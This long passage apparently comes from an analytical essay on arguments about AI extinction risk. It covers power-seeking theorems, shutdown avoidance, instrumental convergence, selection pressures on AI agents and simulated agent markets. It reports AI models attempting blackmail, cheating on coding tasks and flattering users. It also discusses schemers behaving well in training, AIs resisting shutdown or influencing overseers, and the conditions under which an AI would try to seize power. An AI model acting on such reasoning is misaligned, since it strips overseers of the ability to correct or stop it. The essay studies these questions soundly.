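or about one in a billion billion. This works because the atom has the same 50% chance of decaying in every minute and can't turn back afterward. There is a similar argument about AI, that a disaster which can happen at any time will happen eventually. If the risk of an irreversible catastrophe were 2% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be about 13%. But atoms don't learn from experience, and people might. If the annual risk started at 2% and halved every ten years, the chance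 of avoiding a catastrophe forever would be about 67%. The endpoint then depends on what people do along the way.

Some atoms also decay in more than one way. A potassium-40 atom becomes calcium about 89% of the time and argon about 11% of the time. We can be sure that it will decay eventually without knowing what it will become. Likewise, someone who is sure that a superintelligence will arrive still has to ask what kind it will be.

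One participant pointed out that a sound theory of an endpoint usually implies something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, though perhaps not its color. People who predicted in early 2020 that Covid would infect millions within five months also had expectations for the second month. Anyone who knows why the ice cube melts also knows that the water will get cooler. Another participant offered human flight as a counterexample. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that people would one day fly, without knowing what the machines would look like. But that was a forecast that something possible would eventually happen, like the forecast that someone will build a superintelligence. Leonardo could infer very little from it about how airplanes would affect the world.

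Two critics argue that the book's endpoint depends on a particular path. Clara Collier, replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, says the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically different from earlier systems. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a sympathetic review, criticizes the book for neglecting the period just before superintelligence, when AIs will already be much more powerful than today's and researchers will be used to seeing them misbehave.

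Barnett and colleagues think developers can use this period to find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradual progress to raising dragons, which can "look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they are mature, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but it helps less with problems that appear only once an AI can resist correction, and nobody knows how many of those there will be.

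### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory behind the book is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about AIs weaker than a superintelligence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with this.

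Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from current AIs in the book's online appendix. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users. They consider these signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, antisemitism and flattery are all very human, and rare in conversations with chatbots. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but the examples still support the weaker claim that AIs trained with current methods do things their developers didn't intend.

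The dispute is sharper over good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's insistence that it is friendly isn't much evidence, because developers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could argue the same way about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. However, we have long experience with coworkers and their cookies, and nobody trained this coworker to bring them through thousands of rounds of correction. Good behavior is weaker evidence about an AI when developers trained for it than when they didn't. Bad behavior that persists despite training is stronger evidence than either.

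How much friendly chatbots count against the theory depends on what the theory implied about them beforehand. Suppose they had a 99% chance of appearing if the theory is wrong and a 90% chance if it is right. Seeing them should then reduce the odds of the theory by only about 9%. If the second figure were 50%, seeing them should cut the odds roughly in half. The lack of earlier written predictions matters because people who estimate these chances after seeing the result will be tempted to choose convenient ones.

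People worried about alignment correctly warned that AIs would exploit loopholes in their instructions, but another commenter on the essay notes that researchers saw this long before, so this prediction also deserves somewhat less credit. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist received rewards for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. Both sides expect behavior like this, so more examples do little to decide between them.

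Other commenters thought the demand for data was misguided. If some dangerous behavior appears only in very capable AIs, both sides expect not to see it in weaker ones, and people have to judge the argument on its logic. That is a fair defense of using theory, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, because nobody has been able to test the theory on very capable AIs. Alexander puts the book's implied probability of extinction at around 95–99%. Each step of a seven-step argument would have to be more than 99% certain for the conclusion to reach even 95%.

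The two sides also differ in what could prove them wrong. In the 2024 discussion, Kokotajlo claimed that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, and someone answered with a religious example. If Jesus appeared tomorrow, that would refute the prediction that he will never return, but no ordinary day can refute the prediction that he will. Kokotajlo replied that every ordinary day is slight evidence against his return. Days before anyone builds a superintelligence, however, aren't even slight evidence against the book's claim, which is about what happens if someone does. A superintelligence that left people alive would refute the claim, but if the claim is true, building one to test it would kill everyone.

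Parts of the theory are easier to test. Developers' fixes should keep working as AIs become more capable and face situations further from their training if Barnett and colleagues are right, but should fail more often if Yudkowsky and Soares are. Either side could record in advance how often it expects the fixes to fail.

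## A theorem that most goals favor keeping options open

People who want different things often want the same means. A painter and a horse breeder can both use money, so we can predict that both would accept a gift of $10,000 even if we don't know how they would spend it. Instrumental convergence is the corresponding claim about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares need something like it to conclude that an AI with unknown goals would kill everyone.

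The idea goes back to "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but it couldn't win games if it were turned off. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This wording allows for designers who do counteract them.

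In 2012, Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis. He wrote that some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that wants paperclips should resist having its goal changed, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

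This is a coarse prediction based on steering, but it wouldn't require knowing the agent's target. However, "a wide range" is vague. Sharadin adds, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) states part of the thesis precisely enough to prove it. The paper describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. The agent counts a reward $t$ steps away at $\gamma^t$ times its value, so an agent with $\gamma$ near 0 cares only about the next step and one with $\gamma$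 near 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward when rewards are discounted this way.

Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, they keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with any function of what is on the screen. They then define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

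$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the reward that an optimal policy earns starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite for very patient agents.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end receives the same reward forever, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With $m$ states to choose from, the average is $m/(m+1)$. Even shutdown has a power of 1/2 by this measure, because some reward functions give a high reward for being off.

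An agent can have power in this sense without having power over people. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. The more powerful state is not always the one that most goals favor. In one small environment they constructed, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals for which a state is especially valuable can raise its power.

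### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about most of them requires a way of counting. Turner and colleagues compare each function with its permutations, the functions you get by shuffling its rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, called shutdown, garden and library, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign those rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other four. The same is true for any three different numbers, so even if a reward function strongly favors shutdown, most of its permutations don't.

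The general proof works by pairing goals. Suppose one set of options contains a copy of another, smaller set, and some reward function favors the smaller set. Swapping the rewards of the smaller set with those of its copy produces a reward function that favors the larger set. Each goal that favors the smaller set therefore has its own counterpart that favors the larger one, so goals favoring the smaller set can never be a majority. The proof requires the environment to have the right symmetry, and Turner and colleagues show that many environments where an agent can be shut down have it. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of long-run patterns of play available. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

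The result applies to any particular state, so a patient agent also tends not to end up in the library. We can predict with some confidence that the agent will end up somewhere other than shutdown, but we can't say where, and the possibilities include both tending a garden and conquering the world.

### One ending among k

The symmetry gives an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose a patient agent can reach any of $k$ permanent end states, one of which is shutdown, and that their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Rewards along the way are negligible next to a reward that lasts forever, so the agent picks the end state with the highest reward. Each one is equally likely to have it, so

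$$P(\text{shutdown}) = \frac{1}{k}.$$

The agent prefers shutdown 10% of the time with 10 end states and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

The agent's patience matters. If one door leads to shutdown and another leads to a corridor to the nine other end states, an agent with $\gamma$ near 0 compares only shutdown with the corridor, and chooses shutdown half the time.

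It also matters which end states the agent can find. Turner and colleagues point out that someone buying a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. If an agent knows how to reach only 10 of 1,000 end states, the relevant figure for shutdown is 1/10. A more capable agent would find more end states, so on this calculation shutdown becomes less attractive as capability grows.

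### When training favors some endings

Developers don't draw an AI's rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard. They also say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

A small change to the worked case shows how much this matters. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1 as before, but suppose that training adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for shutdown. The probability that shutdown comes out best is then

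$$P(\text{shutdown}) = b + \frac{1-b^k}{k}.$$

If training instead subtracts $b$, the probability is $(1-b)^k/k$.

| End states | No effect of training | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 59.5% | 87.5% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 51% | 0.00003% |

With a bonus, the number of alternatives soon stops mattering. The probability never falls below $b$, because that is the chance that the reward for shutdown is above 1, where no other reward can reach. (This depends on the rewards having a maximum. If they follow a bell curve, a few of a great many end states will have extremely high rewards, and a fixed bonus slowly loses its effect.)

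The penalty is there because training could also favor power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that a schemer would earn high rewards in training by behaving well, so training would reinforce the goals that motivated it. Someone who accepts this argument should expect the true figure to be below $1/k$, while someone who thinks developers can teach a system to accept shutdown should expect it to be above.

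### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, look for a set of goals over which the symmetry still holds after training. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. These goals all lead to the same behavior in training, so we can't use the training results to distinguish them.

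Suppose the agent later enters a new state from which it can reach only other new states, including shutdown and $n$ states it can keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those $n$ states does not change what the agent did in training. So each goal that favors shutdown has $n$ counterparts that fit the training equally well and favor avoiding shutdown. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown. If $n$ is 9, that is at least 90%, which matches the 10% chance of shutdown with 10 end states.

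The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that it is patient and that rewards are never negative. (The agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model, so if all rewards were negative, it might prefer to shut down.) The proof also assumes that training picks uniformly at random among the compatible goals, which is hard to believe. Someone who learned in Chicago to stop at red lights will also stop at them in Denver, even at intersections they have never seen. If we could freely shuffle the rewards of unfamiliar states, that driver would be as likely to run the light as to stop. Krakovna and Kramar first describe goals in terms of features of states, such as the color of the light, but then simplify by giving each state its own reward.

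A system may still learn the wrong feature in training, as the video-game agent did when it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. It might learn to stop when a supervisor is watching rather than whenever somebody asks. So behavior in new situations is probably more predictable than Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implies, but it isn't necessarily safer.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that good behavior is. This is useful because such an agent also has no need to deceive people to avoid shutdown.

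Turner's later work moved in a similar direction. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. His essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues against the view that the danger lies in the set of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had written that a random plan would very probably kill everyone if it succeeded at something as ambitious as emulating a human brain. Turner notes that this is a claim about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Both require an assumption about which plans or goals are likely. The world determines how much success an AI would have to give up to be safe, but whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions.

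A commenter replied with an example from physics. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided, even though a device that tracked the particles could in principle trap more. The commenter left open whether AI is a similar case. One difference is that someone closing an ordinary door ignores where the particles are, while developers adjust training in response to what a system does, as the device would, though they may not do it very well.

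### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments from convergence run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

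The argument for an AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but people often defend only the first. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Getting from the second claim to the third requires ruling out agents that want some power but not that much. Most people, for example, want a salary but wouldn't want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take AI risk seriously, similarly concede that states can seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

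Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues don't establish the third claim. If an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, which would help explain the attempt. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, so an AI that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

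Clark's paper offers a partial reply. An AI that valued human welfare would have a strong reason not to kill people, but it might still want to reduce the chance that they override it, which it could do by influencing its overseers or making itself indispensable. Since only a few people can override it, harm to them would barely change a population's total welfare. Concern for people in general may therefore not protect their control over the AI. Losing that control would be serious, but much less so than extinction. Clark also excludes agents that are unsure of their goals or expect to benefit from correction.

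### Dreamland

Thorstad also proposes replacing the theorem's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. With 91 states in Dreamland and nine end states elsewhere, a patient agent would go to Dreamland 91% of the time if each state's reward were drawn independently.

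Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could easily fix the problem by telling their AIs about Dreamland. Or defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this answer, but it means giving up the count of states. If all 91 states in Dreamland always have the same reward, they amount to a single option, and the chance of going there falls back to 10%. If the nine other end states are also alike in everything the agent cares about, the chance is 50%. The probability depends on how the states are grouped, as it did when people estimated the chance of extinction by listing scenarios.

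For an agent that cares about the outside world, the outcomes it can reach by acting do differ more than various ways of counting sheep. But that it cares about the outside world is an assumption about its goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little from permutations about how a particular agent will behave. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the permutations of those values give a crime the highest value. It doesn't follow that he has a 75% chance of committing one, or even that he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more likely to commit one.

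This is a sound objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligence with imperfect but reasonable training would reliably conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. This assumes that the system would act on what it learns about morality. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, implies that a system could understand morality perfectly without being motivated by it.

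### Biases instead of guarantees

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, what Thorstad disputes, and supposes that a superintelligence called Sia gets its desires at random. Gallow then asks what Sia would do if it were ideally rational, and proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people into computers.

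With more acts, or a sequence of choices, Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, since a mix of many possible results is rarely as attractive as getting Sia's favorite result for certain. In one example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new ones that will make it choose $a$. By keeping them it gets the better of two results, and by changing them it gets only one. If the values of all three are independent draws from one distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. (The thesis is contested even here. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve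 its goals.)

The third bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia prefers it to all the others, which again has probability $1/k$ when there are $k$ prizes.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias toward survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires may well choose to play. Killing everyone could also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other thinking agents tend to force decisions on it.

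An outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion favor round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more probable answer than 456,034, but a bet on either would almost certainly lose. In one-off decisions where Sia may care about the acts themselves, random desires never entirely rule out an act. Gallow proves that each of $n$ acts has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 12.5% when there are four.

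Clark replies that shutdown is bad for any goal that takes time to achieve, however common or rare such goals are, but concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Power that can't be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea while assuming as little as possible. Tarsney was responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The agents in the model maximize expected utility and have random utility functions that favor no outcome in advance. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more, where an option is a probability distribution over outcomes. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of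 options extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the larger set and will accept a small risk to get it.

This helps explain why most goals would favor survival. A destroyed agent can't affect anything further, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same results by doing nothing. Dreamland doesn't undermine this argument, which relies on one set of options containing another, not on how many states each has. Gallow had complained that an ability gained without giving anything up is by definition never harmful, which is as true of birthday candles as of power. Tarsney replies that an agent's willingness to make sacrifices and take risks for power is a substantive result.

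But real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and then there may be no fact about which position is more powerful. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

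| Agent | Expected utility if it can eliminate one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. To predict which of these two positions an agent will choose, we therefore need to know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose.

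The problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No position could be better for any agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent expects $u$ if it doesn't try to seize power. It should try if its chance of success is above $u$. An AI with $u = 0.3$ would try at any chance above 30%, while one with $u = 0.95$ would need a chance above 95%. So the forecast depends on the AI's strength and on how well it expects to do without trying. It also assumes that the AI has no aversion to seizing power as such.

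Tarsney doesn't think the tendency is safe to ignore just because Gallow and Thorstad doubt its size, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney takes no position on whether real AIs will have anything like random goals, and notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

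Absolute power may also be out of reach. In a world with many powerful agents, as in human society today, even the strongest can't come close to it. Trying to gain power in such a world is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

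## Populations of AI agents in a simulated market and in simulated communities

Someone who can't predict what an AI agent will want may still be able to predict which kinds of agents will become common. Suppose companies keep copying the AI systems that earn money and drop the ones that don't. After enough rounds, most systems in use will have traits that earn money, whatever their developers intended. This prediction relies on selection, the process by which dark moths replaced light ones in sooty forests.

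### Economic selection

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies this reasoning to AI as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He defends forecasts about advanced AI against the common objection that nobody knows how engineers will build it. Astronomers, he points out, predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and biologists had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

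Natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem likely to meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers base new versions on old ones, and buyers prefer some to others. The Price equation then gives the change in the average value of any trait $z$ from one generation to the next:

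$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, and $\Delta z$ is how much those copies differ from it. The first term measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures any bias in the copying. The equation does not involve genes, so it applies to AI systems as well as to moths.

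Small advantages compound over repeated rounds of copying. If companies copy one design 10% more often than another in each round, and the two start out equally common, the favored design makes up 52% of the total after one round and 99% after 50. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become so short that several could pass within minutes.

Hendrycks can't tell from the equation alone which traits will spread, so he needs further arguments. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. An AI that is hard to switch off will also stay in use longer than one that isn't. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish ones will outcompete them.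 He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

He uses "selfish" very broadly, for behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others and with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. Selection favors selfish AIs in this sense almost by definition, because a design that spreads less can't become more common. But the definition covers a program that replaces bookkeepers as well as one that seizes power, so evidence that AIs will be selfish in this sense is of little help in predicting how many will seize power.

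Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. People could inspect the rules that Deep Blue followed. Its successors taught themselves to play and played better, but their developers could no longer inspect how they chose a move. This is a good example of competition removing a desirable trait that it didn't reward, but it doesn't show that competition produces AIs that work against people.

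### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument that requires neither selfish AIs nor a sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs can fill these roles more cheaply, an institution that replaces people will do better than one that doesn't, and people will have less leverage over it. Losses of income and political influence can reinforce each other, since people with less income tend to have less influence, which makes it harder to protect their income. People might eventually be unable to regain control, even though nobody intended to take it from them.

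This is a coarse prediction that depends on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them, not on which ministry or company automates first. Oil-rich states offer some evidence, since a government funded by oil revenue can ignore its citizens, and many do. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people in many countries also keep their pensions without working, because they can vote. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows whether votes and property rights would still protect people if almost everyone, like pensioners, no longer worked.

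### An arithmetic market

Arguments like these have mostly been theoretical, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents evolved. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as $(60494 \times 65125) - (15306 \times 43936)$. They all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. They had no calculator and could work only by writing out the steps.

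Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

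Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told the payment rule, the agents' results or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents also had no memory between rounds. None of them could plan how to survive, so any adaptation had to come from which prompts stayed in the market.

The researchers also ran a neutral version with no money, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. This version shows how rewriting alone changes the prompts, which is the second term of the Price equation. They ran each version ten times, and the table gives the averages.

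| | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

To break even, an agent has to be right 80% of the time in the market with fines and use no more than 100 tokens in the market with charges. At first, the average agent in either market was losing over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth. By the last round, the average agent was making about 70 units in the market with fines but still losing about 60 in the market with charges. Selection for shorter answers therefore hadn't finished when the experiment ended.

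Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, from 38% to 67%, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute to selection only the statistically significant differences from the neutral version: higher accuracy in the first market, and lower accuracy and token use in the second. The longer answers in the first market may come from the rewriting.

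The most interesting result is the fall in accuracy to 10% in a market that put no price on accuracy at all. The Price equation shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the tokens an agent uses and $a$ its accuracy, and suppose for simplicity that the number of copies it leaves depends only on tokens, with $w = c - bt$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, a) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, a).$$

If agents that write more are also more accurate, the right-hand side is negative, and selection for short answers reduces accuracy. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents and about as strong in the neutral version as in the two markets, so it is a property of the model rather than of the market. Someone who knew only the payment rule could have predicted the shorter answers, but to predict the errors they would also have needed to know that this model does arithmetic badly unless it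 writes out the steps. With a calculator, the agents would probably have lost little accuracy under the same charges.

### What repeated from run to run

The broad traits of the outcome were very repeatable, but the finer details were less so. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the ten runs with fines and didn't rise in any of the ten with charges for tokens, and every run with fines ended with higher accuracy than every run with token charges.

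The number of surviving lineages was fairly repeatable too. In eight of the ten runs with charges for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. But the payment rule doesn't help a forecaster predict which lineage will take over. For that, they would need to read the 20 founding prompts and find out how the model responded to each. Chance also plays a part, since about two thirds of the lineages died out even in the neutral version, where no prompt had any advantage. The death of a lineage is therefore weak evidence that it was worse than the others.

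The wording of the prompts varied most, although their gist was predictable. Prompts that evolved under fines included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Under charges for tokens, one prompt included "You are a silent calculator" and another "Silence is mandatory". Nobody could have predicted those exact sentences, but it would have been safe to guess that charging for tokens would lead to prompts that discourage showing the work.

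The experiment shows that Lewontin's conditions are enough to change a population of AI agents in ways that go against the evident purpose of their original prompt, which described a service that answers arithmetic questions. It gives less support to Hendrycks's prediction about selfishness, because the market that penalized errors produced careful agents. The researchers also made selection easy by tuning some settings in a pilot, using a single model, and deciding themselves that the most profitable prompts would be copied. The agents never traded, negotiated or set prices.

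### Communities that argue for eight rounds

Agents can also change one another's behavior directly, without any dying out. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied this in 9,600 simulated communities of 32 agents. They ran each combination of four language models, 60 questions and ten networks four times. Forty of the questions were mathematics problems with two possible answers, and each agent had seen the solution to a different problem. The other 20 were political statements to agree or disagree with, and each agent played a person with a given background and personality.

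The network determined which agents exchanged messages and whether they were on friendly terms. In each of eight rounds, every agent read the latest messages from its friendly and unfriendly connections, gave its opinion and wrote a short message with one reason for it.

El and colleagues then ignored what the messages said and tried to predict the opinions with a rule from the physics of magnets. If $s_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on which side agent $j$ takes, the probability that agent $i$ chooses +1 in the next round is

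$$P(s_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(a \sum_{\text{friendly}} s_j + b \sum_{\text{unfriendly}} s_j + g_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly an agent follows each kind of connection, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning on the question. El and colleagues estimated these from some of the questions and tested the rule on others.

Most agents keep the same opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts "no change" can score well. To prevent this, El and colleagues gave equal weight to agents that changed sides and agents that didn't, and to both answers. Always predicting "no change" then scores 50% one round ahead. Their rule for predicting individual agents scored 75–86%, depending on the model and the type of question. When it had only the initial opinions and had to predict all eight rounds, its errors accumulated and the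 score fell to 61–77%, still clearly better than guessing.

They defined five types of group. A group that starts without a clear majority can stay split or form a majority, and a group that starts with a majority can keep it, lose it or reverse it. Simulations with the fitted rule got the share of each type wrong by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics, and by 10 at worst. These results are good for the common types but less impressive for the rarer ones, since groups that lost or reversed their majority made up only about 11–12% even in two of the models where this happened fairly often.

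El and colleagues report that reruns with the same agents, network and question "frequently disagree" about which type a group belongs to. They therefore claim only that the fitted rule gives the right mix of types, not that it predicts what a particular group will do. Averaging helps the rule get the mix right. For instance, the rule makes too many agents switch back and forth, but those errors largely cancel out at the group level.

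### Why the groups make up their minds

Agents usually began with weak opinions and ended with strong ones. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that every agent listens equally to all the others and has no leaning of its own, and let $m$ be the average opinion, from −1 to +1. The group then settles where

$$m = \tanh(Km),$$

where $K$ is the strength of social influence compared with the randomness in each agent's choices. If $K$ is 0.5, the only solution is $m = 0$, and the group stays evenly split. If $K$ is 1.5, zero is no longer stable, and there are two attractors at about +0.86 and −0.86. About 93% of the agents end up on the same side, but which side it is depends on small differences at the start.

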